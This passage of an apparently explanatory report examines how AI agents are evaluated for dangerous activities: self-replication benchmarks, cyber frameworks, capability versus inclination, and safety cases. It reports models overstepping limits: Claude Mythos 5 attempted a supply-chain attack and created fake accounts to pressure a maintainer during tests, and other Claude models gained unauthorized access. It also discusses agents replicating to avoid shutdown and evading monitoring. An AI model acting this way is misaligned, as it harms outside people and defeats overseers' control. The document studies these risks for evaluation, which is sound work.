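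But a developer that waited for the last tasks to be automated would act too late, since Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people were still in charge. Separate triggers would be safer. A sustained rise in the overall pace should lead to stronger security and monitoring, whatever the task ratings. A move from 4 to 5 on any decision about what to train or release should require outside review, even if the other 59 tasks haven't changed.

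Some of the data for such triggers already exist. OpenAI's November follow-up measures how researchers divide their time, which is needed to estimate $s$. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Both companies publish by choice and use their own categories. If they reported working time and AI's share of the work for each of Epoch AI's six categories, outsiders could compare the two companies and see whether Decide was changing, without either company revealing what its experiments were about.

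## Dangerous activities that occupational lists leave out

O\*NET surveys people at ordinary US workplaces about their duties, so it contains only lawful work. It leaves out an AI agent copying itself to new machines, acquiring money or computing power without permission, or running a criminal operation, so a benchmark map based on it can't show these activities as gaps. Because none of them is a job, evaluators also can't list the tasks involved by starting from what workers do, as they can for AI research.

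Much of the work in these activities is still ordinary. Someone running a fraud has to write to strangers, keep records, answer complaints and move money, and O\*NET has similar tasks under sales, bookkeeping and customer service. Fraud differs from ordinary business because it involves deceit and lacks permission, which task statements don't cover. An agent's score on sales letters is therefore some evidence about whether it could write fraudulent ones, but no evidence about whether it could hide the scheme from a bank. O\*NET describes the work of fraud examiners, but detecting fraud involves different steps from committing it.

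### Self-replication in four parts

Self-replication is one such activity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the software that runs them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, broke self-replication into testable parts in RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark.

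RepliBench has 20 evaluations in four domains. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the best score in each domain among five leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The domains don't come from an occupational list, but each has a lawful counterpart:

| Domain | Best score | Similar lawful work | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | 80% | Copying a model's files for an employer | The owner hasn't agreed |
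| Obtain computing power | 84% | Renting servers and paying for them | The agent has to pass identity checks meant for people |
| Replicate onto the new machine | 46% | Installing software and getting it to run | The software is the agent itself |
| Persist there | 70% | Keeping a service running | Somebody may be trying to stop it |

System administrators do lawful versions of nearly all the steps an agent would take to replicate itself, so an agent that does well on their O\*NET tasks can probably handle much of the technical side of replication. But their job doesn't include getting past a bank's identity check under false pretenses or staying on a machine after its owner wants them gone.

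The lawful and dangerous versions of a task sometimes involve exactly the same actions. One scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives an agent a normal administrator's job, keeping an AI service responsive as demand changes, and tests whether it replicates itself to do so. A newer scenario adds an automated process that regularly scales the service down to reclaim resources, which might lead an agent to make copies to avoid being shut down. The commands could be identical in both scenarios, so an evaluator has to know what the agent had permission to do and, as far as possible, why it made the copies.

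The institute tracked 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent.

The four domain scores in the table average 70 percent, but replication requires every part to work. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through all four would be

$$0.80 \times 0.84 \times 0.46 \times 0.70 \approx 0.22$$

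No actual agent had this 22 percent chance, because the best scores may belong to different models and each combines several simplified tasks.

An attacker may not need all four parts either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. A person who uses a model with public weights does not need to steal them and can rent the first server lawfully. Only the last two domains remain, and the same calculation gives 32 percent for them. An agent acting alone would need its own weights, and the most capable models may also need specialized hardware that is hard to find.

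A year ago, at the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, which would require completing several actions in sequence undetected. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports that models can break into machines and copy themselves onto them, and describes a chain of copies across machines in different places. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy such agents.

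A review from October 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two relevant studies had opposite results. But their review covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. They also rated the quality of the evidence, and they stress that a weak rating doesn't mean the risk is unlikely.

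Uuk and colleagues' criticism of the tests will probably stay relevant longer than the rating. None of the 19 studies did well on external validity, the degree to which results hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous abilities. They can't, for example, release a self-copying agent on the open internet to see whether it survives. Evaluators will have to judge that ability from tests of its separate steps, or from a simulated internet that may be easier or harder than the real one.

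### Cybersecurity work that serves both sides

Cybersecurity is an intermediate case because O\*NET has an occupation for penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses. Their skills are much the same as a criminal hacker's, and the main difference is that they have the owner's permission.

The NICE Framework describes cybersecurity work in more detail than O\*NET does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains it for employers and educators. According to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025), the March 2025 version had 41 work roles, 942 task statements and 1,169 statements about knowledge and skills. NIST's *NICE Framework* website links to a table, maintained by CSET, that matches the work roles to O\*NET codes. An evaluator could use the table to connect an agent's results in one role to O\*NET's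 data on the matching occupation.

The framework covered more offensive cyber work before NIST removed 12 military and intelligence roles in the March 2025 version. One was an exploitation analyst, who uses authorized resources "to penetrate targeted networks". NIST removed the roles because separate parts of US law govern them and the Department of Defense (DoD) already maintains its own list of them. DoD's *Cyber Workforce Framework* has 74 work roles, including some for people who enable cyber operations. An evaluator who used only the civilian list would miss much lawful work that resembles what criminals do.

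The removal also gives a rough idea of how much the two sides share. NIST had attached 789 statements to the 12 roles but withdrew only 275 of them. It kept the other 514 because the remaining roles use them too, or because they might be useful elsewhere. The framework's totals suggest that about 180 of the roughly 280 statements withdrawn in that release were tasks, although tasks had made up less than half of all statements. The offensive roles seem to have differed from the others more in what people did than in what they had to know. This evidence is rough, since some of the 12 roles involved planning or translation and had little to do with breaking into systems.

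No published evaluation of AI agents appears to be organized by NICE's work roles, though *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on both attack and defense, cites the framework. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise by governments, groups its tests by threat: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. For the cyber tests, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on existing benchmarks. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of data in a computer system. Security professionals practice on such challenges, so a good score shows skill that could help attackers or defenders.

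The AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, much as job descriptions do. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. This scale is easy to understand, but it can mislead in the same way as an O\*NET label, because an expert with ten years' experience can do hundreds of things that the tests don't include. In December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By 2026, it described the length as doubling every few months, faster than before.

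The best-known list of attackers' techniques is ATT&CK, which the US nonprofit MITRE compiles from methods seen in real intrusions. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, staying there or taking data out. ATT&CK suits a watch list better than NICE does because it includes unlawful acts and shows what each one is for. But an agent could learn many techniques without being able to choose among them and carry an attack through to the end. NICE's roles include planning and analysis, which an attacker also needs. Both lists are based on what people have already done. For example, MITRE usually adds a technique to ATT&CK only after someone has used it.

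### How much warning a broad score can give

An evaluator could argue that separate lists of dangerous activities are unnecessary, because the abilities behind dangerous acts are mostly general. An agent that can install software, write convincing letters and recover from its own mistakes is more useful to criminals as well as employers. If so, evaluators should be able to see danger coming from rising scores on ordinary work, before anyone has tested the dangerous acts.

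The AI Security Institute's results are consistent with this. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40 percent of them. RepliBench scores rose over roughly the same period. An evaluator who saw only the software results would have had good reason to start testing for replication.

But almost every measure of AI ability rose in those two years, so this is weak evidence that one predicts another. A better check would compare models released at about the same time to see whether those better at office work are also better at replication. General ability may predict such differences poorly. For example, two models that were close on DAYJOB's finance tasks differed by a factor of two on its health care tasks, though both sets of tasks are ordinary office work.

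Broad scores can also raise false alarms by making models look more capable than they are. In biology, models overtook PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended questions in 2024, but in 2025 they still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

A more serious problem is that averages tend to hide sudden improvements. If an agent went from complete failure to complete success in just one of GDPval's 44 occupations, its average would rise by just over two percentage points. A dangerous ability can be much narrower than an occupation, and it may not correspond to any task in the average. Broad scores are useful for deciding when to run specific tests and which new models to test first, but a low or steady average is no reason to skip those tests.

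### What agents can do and what they would do

RepliBench measures how well an agent replicates itself when told to. It gives little information about whether the agent would do so uninstructed, and occupational tests give even less. Employers can usually assume that an accountant who knows how to embezzle won't do it, because of conscience and the threat of prison. Evaluators have much less reason to assume this of an agent. METR's June 2026 progress report treats the two questions separately (METR, 2026). One part covers agents' abilities, and another plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped the user's limits and how deceptive it was.

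At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously. The following July, its cyber tests produced a different kind of unauthorized act. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. The worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), was an attempted supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others rely on). The model also created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. The attack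 caused no real-world harm.

A benchmark score for cyber ability would have been the same whether or not the model stayed inside the test. The incident also shows that a model's own statements are weak evidence of how it will act. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Based on older studies, Uuk and colleagues recommended that evaluators test for deception by observing behavior rather than by asking models about themselves.

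A rate for such behavior is meaningful only alongside the circumstances in which evaluators measured it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Nine runs in 43 and four cases in hundreds of millions can both be correct, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

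### A safety case that depends on limited ability

The chance that an agent causes a particular harm can be divided into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{able and tries})$$

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an agent can do something catastrophic, a 10 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 percent. If the agent's successor can definitely do it and the other two figures stay the same, the risk rises to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can truthfully report low risk without strong evidence that its model is well-behaved.

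METR thinks Anthropic was in roughly this position in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It first argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Later steps concerned how well-behaved the models were and how well safeguards would limit the damage if they weren't.

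Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR and agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

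METR's review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR's agreement isn't based on separate tests. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, although it removed nothing. If anything, that right makes METR's criticism more credible, because Anthropic had reasons to prefer a gentler review.

If low risk depends mainly on limited ability, showing that risk is low requires measuring ability well. METR had already struggled to do this for Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no earlier public model had solved. The tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion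 relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. As these capabilities improve, a safety argument based on limited ability therefore becomes less certain as well as less likely to be true.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the same summer's models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, although the risk of catastrophe was still low.

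Occupational tests are poorly suited to filling this gap. O\*NET has no task that consists of hiding one's work from an employer, and the graders of GDPval or JobBench look only at what the agent hands in. An agent could score perfectly on every lawful task while evaluators learned nothing about its covert capabilities. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

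### Writing a list that starts from the threat

Unlike an occupational list, which connects each task to a worker, a threat-based list has to connect each task to a harmful result. "Rent a server" belongs on both lists, but the threat-based entry should also specify how much the agent may spend, whose identity it may use and what it will run. Without those details, evaluators can't tell whether an agent that passes has done something dangerous or merely useful.

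The entries also need an order, which O\*NET's tasks lack. A self-copying agent, for example, has to find a machine before it can keep running on it. A good list would record which steps depend on others, which steps people could do if the agent can't, and how many attempts an agent can make before someone is likely to notice. It would also include at least one test of the whole sequence in a closed environment, with each step scored separately so that evaluators can see progress before any agent completes the sequence.

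Test conditions matter more for dangerous activities than for office work. A test with safeguards off shows what an attacker could do with stolen or public weights, and a test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do. Publishing only one of these results would mislead some readers. The size of the gap between them depends on the request. For one model tested by the AI Security Institute, experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around the safeguards for one kind of harmful request and more than five hours for requests about biological misuse.

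Ability and inclination need separate entries because a developer would respond differently to each. Uuk and colleagues look at eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and their list mixes the two. Autonomous replication and persuasion are mostly abilities, while self-preservation is mostly an inclination. If a model becomes able to replicate itself, the developer should improve security even if the model has never tried. If a model tries and fails, the developer has to find out why it tried, and can't assume the next model will also fail.

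O\*NET rates tasks by surveying workers, which wouldn't work for dangerous activities. Few criminals would answer honestly, and no workers exist who could rate the importance of self-replication. The ratings would have to come from security specialists, incident records and tests of earlier models, and they should measure how much harm a success could do. Specialists also tend to imagine what a skilled person would do, but an agent could run thousands of copies at once, so the list needs to include methods that no human attacker would have the patience or staff to try.

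Publishing such a list could help people misuse it, a risk that O\*NET doesn't carry. The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests for this reason, but this also prevents most outsiders from checking the tests' quality. GDPval's 220 public tasks don't carry this risk, because materials such as a sample spreadsheet don't help anyone commit a crime. For dangerous activities, evaluators could publish the categories, conditions and results, and let vetted researchers from other organizations inspect the tasks. Those researchers would need the right to publish criticism without the developer's approval, which METR did not have in October.
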